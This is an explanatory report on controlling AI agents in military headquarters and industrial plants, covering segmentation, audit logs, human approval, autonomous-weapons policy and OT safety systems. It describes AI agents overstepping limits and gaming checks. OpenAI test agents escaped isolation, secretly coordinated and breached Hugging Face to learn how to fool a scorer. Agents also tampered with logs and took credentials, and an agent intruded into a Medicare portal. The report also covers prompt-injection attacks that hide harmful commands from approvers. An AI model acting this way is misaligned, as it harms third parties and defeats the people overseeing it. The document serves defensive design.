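Suppose the headquarters gives the planning assistant its own part of the SECRET network. This is segmentation, which divides a network into zones and allows traffic between them only over a few controlled links. The assistant can reach the document library and the supply system but not the personnel records. It runs small programs, such as one that calculates fuel use, in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the code can affect. Restrictions on outgoing traffic allow the assistant to contact only approved addresses.

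Monitoring covers what happens within those limits. An audit log records each action, and anomaly detection compares the actions with the usual pattern. It might flag a copy that opens 500 reports in an hour when most open 20. Automatic quarantine then cuts the copy off without waiting for a person.

| Control | What it assumes about the program |
|---|---|
| Segmentation | It can't use a service shared between zones as a passage |
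| Sandbox | It won't find an unknown flaw in the sandbox |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | It can't get an approved address to pass its messages on |
| Audit log | It can't change the record |
| Anomaly detection | Its misbehaviour looks different from its normal work |
| Automatic quarantine | It has left no copies, sub-agents or credentials elsewhere |

Most ordinary programs meet these assumptions because they never look for another route. Human attackers do, but they get tired and can try only a limited number of ideas in a day, while an agent can keep trying for as long as somebody pays for the computing.

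Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs DISA and the Pentagon's cyber defence command, said in November that the defences against an AI intruder are the same whether or not anyone intended the attack (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). That is largely true of outside intruders, but less so of the headquarters' own assistant, which starts inside the network with valid credentials.

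### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the most they could do. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software and was connected to the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get out of the test environment. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work independently.

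Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, identified about 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The break-in gained them nothing,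 because OpenAI's own scorer didn't make the check they had anticipated.

Staff had several chances to stop this. In late May, one team saw an agent using the messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, but the leaders handling the problem didn't realise what the messages meant. By 8 July, the agents were outside their isolated environment again.

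Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI investigated only after another alert on 19 July, and discovered that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI claims that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

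METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI provided the account of the earlier warnings and of what the agents did inside its network afterwards, and worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings.

A planning assistant isn't asked to hack anything, and its safeguards would normally be on. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But the conditions that led the agents to overstep their tasks can also occur in ordinary work. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An assistant that lacks a permission it needs also faces an impossible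 task, so it should have an easy way to stop and report the problem.

### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered an Australian government website had been given the ordinary task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on emails and texts released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then exploited a flaw in a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that, according to the Australian government, the agent reached both public and non-public files.

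This internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It presumably needed the internet for research, so blocking access would have been little help. It needed limits on what it could do to the websites it visited, and a monitor to detect when it exceeded those limits.

OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing records of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

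OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or credentials. No published investigation confirms this. A government review finished in November, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that only its 18 recommendations were published, not its findings.

The government accepted all 18 and plans to make AI companies report such incidents under a law due in parliament next year. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty and that they currently decide whether to notify victims, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

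### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The models were still in pre-release testing, according to Axios. On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its initial review had missed, according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). If Anthropic's own account is right, at least part of the isolation failed because somebody had set it up wrongly, and a headquarters could make that mistake as easily as an AI company.

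| Incident | What failed | When the developer noticed | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Isolation, and the response to alerts | 8 days after the break-in began | Hugging Face detected it within days |
| Medicare portal | Limits on the agent, and monitoring | Within 54 days | OpenAI's email, read after 84 days |
| Anthropic's tests | Configuration of the tests, and the first review | By 30 July for tests dating back to April | Anthropic's disclosures in July and September |

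The quickest detection came from a victim with good monitoring of its own. The headquarters should therefore monitor the library and the supply system as well as the assistant, so that a failure in one place doesn't leave everyone unaware.

### What the log has to record

OpenAI found the Medicare incident in old records, so it had recorded at least some of what the agent did, but nobody had looked in time. Reviewers also need records detailed enough to work out why the agent acted, as well as what it did.

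Take the case in which a planted news article leads the assistant to ask for 40,000 litres of fuel, and Captain Hall's token has a limit of 25,000. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User and job | Captain Hall, fuel order for Depot 4 |
| Agent | Planning assistant, copy 7 |
| Model version | Hash of the weights, and version of the system prompt |
| Retrieved inputs | Stock record, port news article, with a hash of each |
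| Tool call | Draft order, 40,000 litres, Depot 4 |
| Permission decision | Refused, over the limit of 25,000 litres |
| Result | No order created |

If the entry left out the retrieved inputs, an investigator would see a trusted assistant asking for too much fuel and couldn't tell a planted instruction from a mistake. The team would also need the model version to repeat the job with the same model. Even then, the answer may differ, so the log should also keep the model's original output. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to have complete transcripts or environments and to be able to run the models themselves.

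If 40 copies of the assistant each act every two seconds through an eight-hour shift, they produce 576,000 log entries a day. Saving the model's full input each time, at perhaps 400 kilobytes, would take about 230 gigabytes a day. Most of that would be repeated copies of the same documents, so the headquarters can store each document once and put only its hash in the log. This cuts each entry to a kilobyte or two and the daily total to about a gigabyte. The headquarters must then keep the old version of any document that changes and protect the whole archive at the level of the most secret report in it.

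People can't read 576,000 entries a day, so software has to sort them. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, completing in hours a reconstruction that would usually have taken days. Its first attempt failed because commercial models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and would not process the attack commands in the logs. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it. Organisations working on a SECRET network would have to do this, since they can't send the logs to an outside supplier.

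Sub-agents need their own log entries, which should give the identity of the agent that started them and the number of the original job. Even these entries would have missed much of what happened at OpenAI, where agents on separate jobs influenced each other through files that nobody had meant them to share. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. A record of official delegations would have shown two unconnected jobs. To explain why the agent went ahead, the log has to cover the shared files and messages it read, as well as documents from the library.

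### Keeping the log away from the agent

The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran what METR and Redwood called a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Separately, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. An agent can delete logs without being hostile. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an update agent that deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider adds a request to "clean up" to a routine job and the agent's permissions allow the deletion.

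The software that passes the assistant's requests to the library and the supply system should therefore write the assistant's log, rather than the assistant itself. That software should send each entry straight to a separate machine where the assistant has no account. A data diode could carry the entries there.

Each entry can also include a hash of the one before it:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

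H is the function that computes the hash. If somebody alters entry 300, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 301. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later hash, and a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would expose that too. The chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written, so the supply system should keep a separate log for comparison.

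### 450 actions before anyone reads the alert

If an agent acts every two seconds and a duty officer reads the alert 15 minutes later, the agent has already completed 450 actions:

15 minutes × 60 seconds ÷ 2 = 450

Since the July incident, OpenAI has told staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. An agent acting every two seconds could take 900 actions in that time, and 700 agents working at that pace could take 630,000. OpenAI eventually aims to have software shut down severe cases automatically.

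In August, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that defences can't depend on people reviewing logs by hand in a crisis, and that the command needs to know of a compromise "in minutes and not months", according to Breaking Defense. He wants networks that defend themselves, using AI agents to counter other AI agents. The Medicare case supports his point about speed, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to find that intrusion.

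Stanton said in September that he couldn't accept an agent making a network change he didn't understand, because it might cut off the radio of an infantryman in contact with the enemy. Still, in November he said the Pentagon must automate such changes to keep up with attackers, but that its networks are too complex to do so safely until it standardises them. He has also suggested testing changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network.

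False alarms could make an automatic defence disruptive even if it works as designed. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless action in 100,000, then 576,000 actions a day will produce about six false alarms. If each one stops all 40 copies for 15 minutes, the logistics staff lose nearly an hour and a half of an eight-hour shift. If it stops only the copy concerned, the other 39 carry on and the staff may hardly notice. An attacker who learns what sets off the detector could also trigger it on purpose, which would stop all 40 copies if the quarantine covers every copy.

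This favours small automatic steps over shutting everything down at once. Software can immediately refuse the suspicious action and take away the copy's permission to draft orders, while still letting it read. If the alarms continue, the software can freeze the copy, keep its memory for investigators, stop its sub-agents and cancel their tokens. Cancelling the tokens matters because, in a separate test at OpenAI, another model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. The duty officer, who knows whether a convoy is waiting for fuel, should normally decide whether to stop the whole service.

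*How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, applies a similar test to software updates, recommending automatic installation where the effect on operations is low. By that standard, an AI company can stop its tests at the first serious alert, because a false alarm would only delay research. The headquarters can do the same while it is trying out a new version of the assistant. Once officers depend on the assistant, the people responsible for supply should help decide which alarms may stop it, and staff should rehearse their response to a false alarm.

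## When does human approval make an AI action safer?

Human approval makes an AI action safer if the approver has enough time and evidence to spot a bad request and can refuse it. Otherwise, it mainly records who approved the action. Approval comes before the action, whereas a duty officer who freezes an AI planning assistant is usually reacting to something it has already done. For autonomous weapons, US policy requires human judgement but not approval of each attack.

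### Four older forms of control

Two-person control means that no one can carry out a dangerous action alone. The US armed forces use it for nuclear weapons, where each person must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of bad requests, both will miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes are independent, but the figure stays at 30 per cent if the second reviewer simply trusts the first.

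Separation of duties assigns the stages of a job to different people, so the clerk who requests a purchase can't also approve the payment. Release authority is the right to permit actions such as sending a message to a lower-classification network or firing a weapon at a target. It comes with appointment to a post, so a skilled operator who sees the target clearly may still lack the authority to fire.

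Under the international law of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of subordinates' war crimes that they never approved, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Nobody can put a program on trial, so people have to answer for what it does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that a June 2026 presidential memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

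The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they want a person's approval as well. But the same planted article may mislead two agents built on the same model, so their agreement provides much less assurance than agreement between two officers with separate sources.

### Judgement, approval and being in the loop

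Official documents and news reports often use three terms as if they meant the same thing.

| Term | What the person does | Example at the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Weighs the facts and risks, possibly long before the action | A commander limits Depot 4 to 25,000 litres a day |
| Human in the loop | Takes a step that the system has to wait for | An officer enters the delivery date |
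| Human approval | Decides whether one particular action goes ahead | Captain Hall reads the order for 20,000 litres and sends it |

An officer who clicks "continue" without reading is in the loop but exercises no judgement. The commander used judgement when setting the daily limit, without approving today's order. A human "on the loop" watches a system act by itself and can stop it.

### What the United States requires for weapons

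Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its central requirement is that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023).

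The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It therefore doesn't require a person to approve every target. The rules depend on the type of weapon and its use.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Not required |
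| Autonomous, with an operator who can stop it | The weapon | Required, except for certain defences against equipment such as incoming missiles |
| Autonomous, without that supervision | The weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a group as broad as every tank of a certain model. Software can find, track and rank the targets, provided that the operator makes the decision. A weapon therefore avoids the senior review even if its operator accepts the software's first suggestion within seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking these steps should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

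Where the directive requires a review, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that it can finish an attack within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, the weapon must stop or ask the operator. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review, but the directive doesn't define "substantial" any more precisely than the rules for updating ordinary AI systems do. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

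The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and all systems that are not weapons, so it would not apply to the planning assistant or to an AI agent that defends a network by disconnecting computers.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that the directive explains neither what an "appropriate" level of judgement is nor who decides. Some flexibility may be justified, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs different supervision from a drone over a city. But without a stated minimum, an outsider can't tell whether a particular weapon meets the requirement.

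The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest available. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the department to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

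Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved such rules this year. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's defence bill would make human judgement a legal requirement without detailing what it should look like. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Those disclosures could reveal more about how human control works in practice than another general requirement for human judgement would.

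### What JSP 936 adds

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, so it would apply to a British version of the planning assistant. It puts five ethical principles into practice, including that people must be clearly responsible for AI systems and their results. Each major part of the ministry needs a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee this.

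Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American wording, this doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and people must still decide what is appropriate for each system. In practice, JSP 936 differs most clearly from the American document in its wider scope and its named officers, but neither document guarantees that a particular approval is sound.

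Oversight rules can also have exceptions. The US Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including on critical infrastructure. But its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the department's own AI directive, including a ban on a particular use, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and can't waive laws or government-wide policy.

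### What a sound approval needs

The limit in Captain Hall's token would still let through a planted order for 25,000 litres when Depot 4 needs 20,000. Only a person who checks the quantity is likely to stop it.

That person has to be accountable for the decision and know enough about fuel supply to make it. Hall asked for the order, so the headquarters might also require a second officer's approval for a large delivery. Naming "the logistics team" as the approver is too vague, because each member can assume that somebody else checked.

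The officer also has to see the exact action, including the quantity, the depot and the delivery date. If the assistant writes the summary on the approval screen, it can describe an order for 20,000 litres while sending one for 25,000. In 2025 the security company Checkmarx demonstrated a related attack, which it called "lies in the loop". Planted text made a coding agent hide a harmful command behind a harmless-looking explanation, and the user approved it. The screen should therefore take its details directly from the order the supply system will carry out.

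Evidence for an approval should come from a source other than the model. The assistant's explanation that "Depot 4 is running low" may repeat the planted article, and asking the assistant to justify itself may produce a more convincing argument for the same mistake. A reading from the depot's tanks would show the officer that 20,000 litres is enough.

Officers need time to make this comparison and the power to refuse without being punished. Organisations can weaken that power by making it harder to use. A September memo on getting anti-drone equipment to units tells Pentagon commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every rejected request needs a signed explanation and goes to a task force. That may prevent lazy refusals, but if approving takes less work than refusing,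 a busy official will be tempted to approve. The memo doesn't change the rules for using the equipment in operations.

Finally, the record has to apply only to the action that the officer approved. The approval software can compute a hash of the complete order and have the officer's smart card sign it:

approval = signature(hash of order, order number, approver, expiry time)

Before carrying out the order, the supply system computes the hash again. It refuses the order if the hash has changed, if it has already carried out that order number or if the approval has expired. These checks prevent an attacker from changing the quantity after the officer signs, or from using Monday's approval to repeat the delivery on Tuesday. However, the signature can't show that the officer read the order.

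### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults from nine countries for this bias. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI system, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make some officers overconfident. But the participants were members of the public, and soldiers who know their equipment may behave differently.

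Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments, also published in 2024, with a total of 558 participants. In a simulation, people looked briefly at images, classified targets as enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave them random advice. When the advice contradicted their judgement, participants changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases. The participants were again civilians, and the task gave them little evidence of their own.

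Later research has tested language models, mostly outside defence. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All of the doctors had received training in AI and were free to ignore the advice. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those given sound advice. The sample was small, and diagnosing a written case is different from approving a fuel order, but the result is a reason not to assume that an expert reviewer will catch the model's mistakes.

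In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task to study what makes people accept errors. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. For the headquarters, this suggests that an officer should be able to refuse an order with one click and leave someone else to correct it.

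The habit NIST warned about, clicking "allow" without thinking, is called approval fatigue. The best public figures on agents come from Anthropic, which reported in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. To measure how well users review requests, Anthropic would have to know what share of the harmful ones they refused.

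Users supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may be replacing routine approvals with closer attention to the agent's progress. This works for a programmer who can undo a bad change, but would be less suitable for an action that takes effect immediately.

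No public experiment appears to have tested how well soldiers decide which requests from a modern AI agent to approve on a real military task. The Pentagon could partly fill this gap by including harmful requests among those its officers review in exercises and publishing how many they caught.

### One reviewer and 600 requests

Suppose the assistant's 40 copies make 600 approval requests during an eight-hour shift, and one officer reviews them all without a break:

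8 × 60 × 60 ÷ 600 = 48 seconds each

If six of the requests are harmful and the officer catches 70 per cent of them, about four are stopped and about two pass:

6 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.8

The 70 per cent figure is an assumption, but a plausible one. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for tools. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Six harmful requests out of 600 is also one in 100. Reading orders is a different task, but people doing either task may stop looking carefully when they almost never find anything.

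If each draft needs the five minutes assumed in the earlier testing examples, 600 drafts would take 50 hours, and the headquarters would need seven reviewers. Software could instead send the officer only the 5 per cent it rates riskiest, which leaves 30 drafts with 16 minutes for each. Harmful drafts would also be more common among these, so suppose the officer catches 85 per cent of the harmful ones that arrive. The number caught then depends on how many of the six harmful drafts the software selects.

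| Harmful requests sent to the officer | Stopped, on average | Passed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 6 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

The officer does about as well as when reviewing everything if five of the six are selected, but if only four are, more harmful requests get through than before, even though the officer has 20 times as long for each decision. Sorting requests this accurately is hard. When Anthropic tested the classifier that replaces some of Claude Code's approval requests on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17 per cent, or about one in six.

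Wherever possible, ordinary software at the headquarters should select the orders that need human approval, using facts the assistant can't change. It could select every order above 10,000 litres, every new destination and every order drafted after the assistant had read public news. It would also need to add up related orders, because otherwise the assistant could split one delivery of 40,000 litres into five that each fall below the threshold. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators should decide when an agent needs approval, never the agent itself.

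The officer should also check a few of the remaining 570 requests. If the software overlooks one harmful request a day and the officer checks 30 at random, the sample will include a harmful one only about once every 19 days. Supervisors can learn faster by inserting known bad requests among the real ones, as airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans. The supply system would have to block any of these requests that an officer approved. The results would show how well the software sorts requests and how well the officer reviews them.

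### When there is no time to ask

The Five Eyes guidance recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. It advises organisations to classify actions by their likely harm and by how easily staff can reverse them. It also acknowledges that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and recommends testing whether an agent can bypass its approval step.

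Military planners object that some defences can't wait for human approval. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in about 33 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer who has to approve each shot has about three seconds per missile, and less once the defending weapon's flight time is included. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 for supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks reflects this problem.

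Human approval may also fail to prevent a mistake when it is hurried. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The system had identified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The soldiers made the decision to fire, but they had about a minute and little independent evidence with which to check the identification. British investigators found that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If the soldiers had waited, the system would probably have corrected its classification as the aircraft changed course.

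People can approve limits in advance, while there is still time to think. Air defence units already work under standing orders. Depending on the order, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, or at anything they haven't identified as friendly. A commander can also limit an automatic defence to one area, the next two hours, and objects moving faster than any civilian aircraft. This approval should expire, because friendly aircraft may enter the area later. Ordinary software can enforce the time, area and speed limits even if the AI system has misidentified the target.

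Another answer is to let AI act alone only when someone can undo the result. An agent defending a network could disconnect an office laptop on its own, but would need approval to erase it. The planning assistant could send routine fuel orders, because officers can cancel them until the fuel leaves the depot. Whether an action can be undone in time depends on who relies on the system it affects. Staff can restore an infantry unit's radio link in a minute, but that may be too late if the unit is under fire.

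The people supervising also need a way to abort. The directive requires that operators of operator-supervised weapons be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A stop button meets that standard only if the operator can recognise the mistake and press it in time. The headquarters can create that time for routine fuel orders by having the supply system hold each one for 20 minutes. A ship's crew can't delay an incoming missile, so they have to make most of the useful judgements before they switch the defence on.

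## What changes when AI is connected to pumps, turbines and power grids?

Engineers at power and water plants set most of their safety limits before the machine starts to act, as a ship's crew does with an automatic missile defence. Hard limits in the controllers and independent shutdown systems have protected people from faulty automation for decades. They also stop an AI model's most extreme mistakes, but not a wrong setting that falls within the limits. The risk therefore depends on whether the model only analyses the plant's data, advises an operator or changes the settings itself.

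### Safety and availability first

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that monitor or drive physical equipment. Staff can unplug an infected office computer and repair it the next day, but unplugging the controller for a town's water pumps could cut the pressure in the pipes and let dirty water seep in through cracks. OT engineers therefore put people's safety first and keeping the process running second, and usually worry less about secrecy.

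OT also leaves less time to respond. When a power line short-circuits, a protective relay detects the fault and a circuit breaker cuts off the line, typically within about five cycles of the alternating current, or about 83 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. A language model that needs two seconds to answer would take 120 cycles, by which time the fault could have damaged equipment or destabilised the grid.

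### From the sensor to head office

Engineers often use the Purdue model to sort a plant's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process. The table applies the model to a water plant. The AI uses in the table come from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries.

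| Level | At a water plant | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump, valves | Supplying data to models |
| 1: local controllers | Controller that sets the pump's speed | Small models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Screens for watching and adjusting one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Database of past readings from the whole plant | Predicting repairs, advising operators |
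| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, planning, head office | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of exported plant data |

Measurements travel up these levels and commands travel down. The AI at Levels 0 to 3 is mostly predictive models, which turn sensor readings into a number or an alarm. Language models are usually kept to Levels 4 and 5, where a mistake must pass through a person or another system before it moves a valve.

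### Controllers and independent shutdowns

A programmable logic controller is the usual kind of controller at Level 1. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs a fixed program and adjusts the pump or valve. An operator gives it a target, called a setpoint, and the controller keeps the process close to that value.

A safety instrumented system brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It is a separate system with its own sensors, logic and valve or switch. On a steam turbine, for example, a governor normally controls the speed by adjusting the steam valves. If the generator suddenly disconnects from the grid, the turbine loses its load and speeds up. If the governor fails to react, a separate overspeed trip shuts off the steam, typically at about 10 per cent above normal speed, before the turbine tears itself apart.

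Suppose a controller lets a process become dangerous once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond to one emergency in 100. If the two fail independently, the plant should expect an accident about once in 1,000 years:

0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

If the controller and the safety system rely on the same sensor, a single fault in that sensor can make the controller cause an emergency and prevent the safety system from detecting it. The accident rate could then be close to the sensor's failure rate.

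Keeping safety systems independent of control systems also helps protect against attackers. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached its safety controllers with malware known as Trisis or Triton. The controllers detected a fault and shut down the plant, which exposed the attack. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends separating control systems from safety systems so that an attacker can't use one to compromise the other.

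Operators have good reason to keep AI out of the safety system altogether. Like the limit on fuel orders, a safety system is often a single comparison that engineers can test completely. International standards grade these systems by how often they may fail when needed, and one of the stricter grades allows fewer than one failure in 1,000 emergencies. By the rule of three, a team would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that a model meets that grade, and would have to repeat them for each new version.

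### What the nine agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance sets out four principles: organisations should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular OT use justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance is voluntary, but some of its detailed advice is firmly worded.

Language models can invent plausible but false information, so the agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They could still be used for tasks such as searching manuals or planning maintenance. It is less clear whether setting a chlorine dose counts as a safety decision, because it is a routine part of operations but a wrong dose can make people ill.

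CISA and its partners want plants to push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent connection back in. They consider network diagrams and control logic especially valuable to attackers because this information stays useful for years. Pressure readings usually matter only briefly, but a model trained on them may retain their patterns for much longer.

A change in the plant's process can also cause drift. The agencies recommend setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. They also recommend continuously updating models with new data, which is hard to combine with careful safety checks. Under CISA's April guide, engineers, safety staff and operators should review each change to an OT system beforehand. A utility that follows both documents would probably have to update its models in occasional, tested batches.

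Operators can lose the skill to run equipment by hand if they rely on a model. The agencies want staff to practise checking the model's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and what staff can see and hear themselves. Operators also need to know how often the model raises false alarms. Suppose a utility has 200 pumps and two will fail next month. A model that catches both but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 198 will produce about 12 alarms, ten of them false. After spending time on false alarms, staff may ignore the real ones.

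Some suppliers now build AI into OT devices, and these devices may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners tell buyers to ask where the model runs, who can use the plant's data and whether the device works without the supplier's cloud. Contracts should require suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and should let operators turn AI features off.

The agencies also want the process to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Adding AI creates new ways for a plant to fail, so operators have to cover these in their safety procedures, along with how to bypass the model.

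### Zero trust for equipment that can't be patched

An old controller may execute any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it. It cannot check a signed token like the one that limits the planning assistant's fuel orders. In their April guide, CISA and other US agencies therefore reject applying office-style zero trust wholesale to OT and recommend adapting individual controls instead.

| Usual control | Problem in OT | Adaptation |
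|---|---|---|
| Prompt patching | Repairs may require a shutdown, and some old devices have no security support | Patch during planned maintenance, and isolate vulnerable devices until then |
| Strong login on every device | Old devices can't support it, and a lockout could be dangerous in an emergency | Require strong login at a secured entry computer, and keep monitored emergency accounts |
| Encrypting all traffic | It can delay urgent commands | Give priority to signing messages, or encrypt outside the device |
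| Active scanning | It can knock an old device offline | Listen to network traffic passively |
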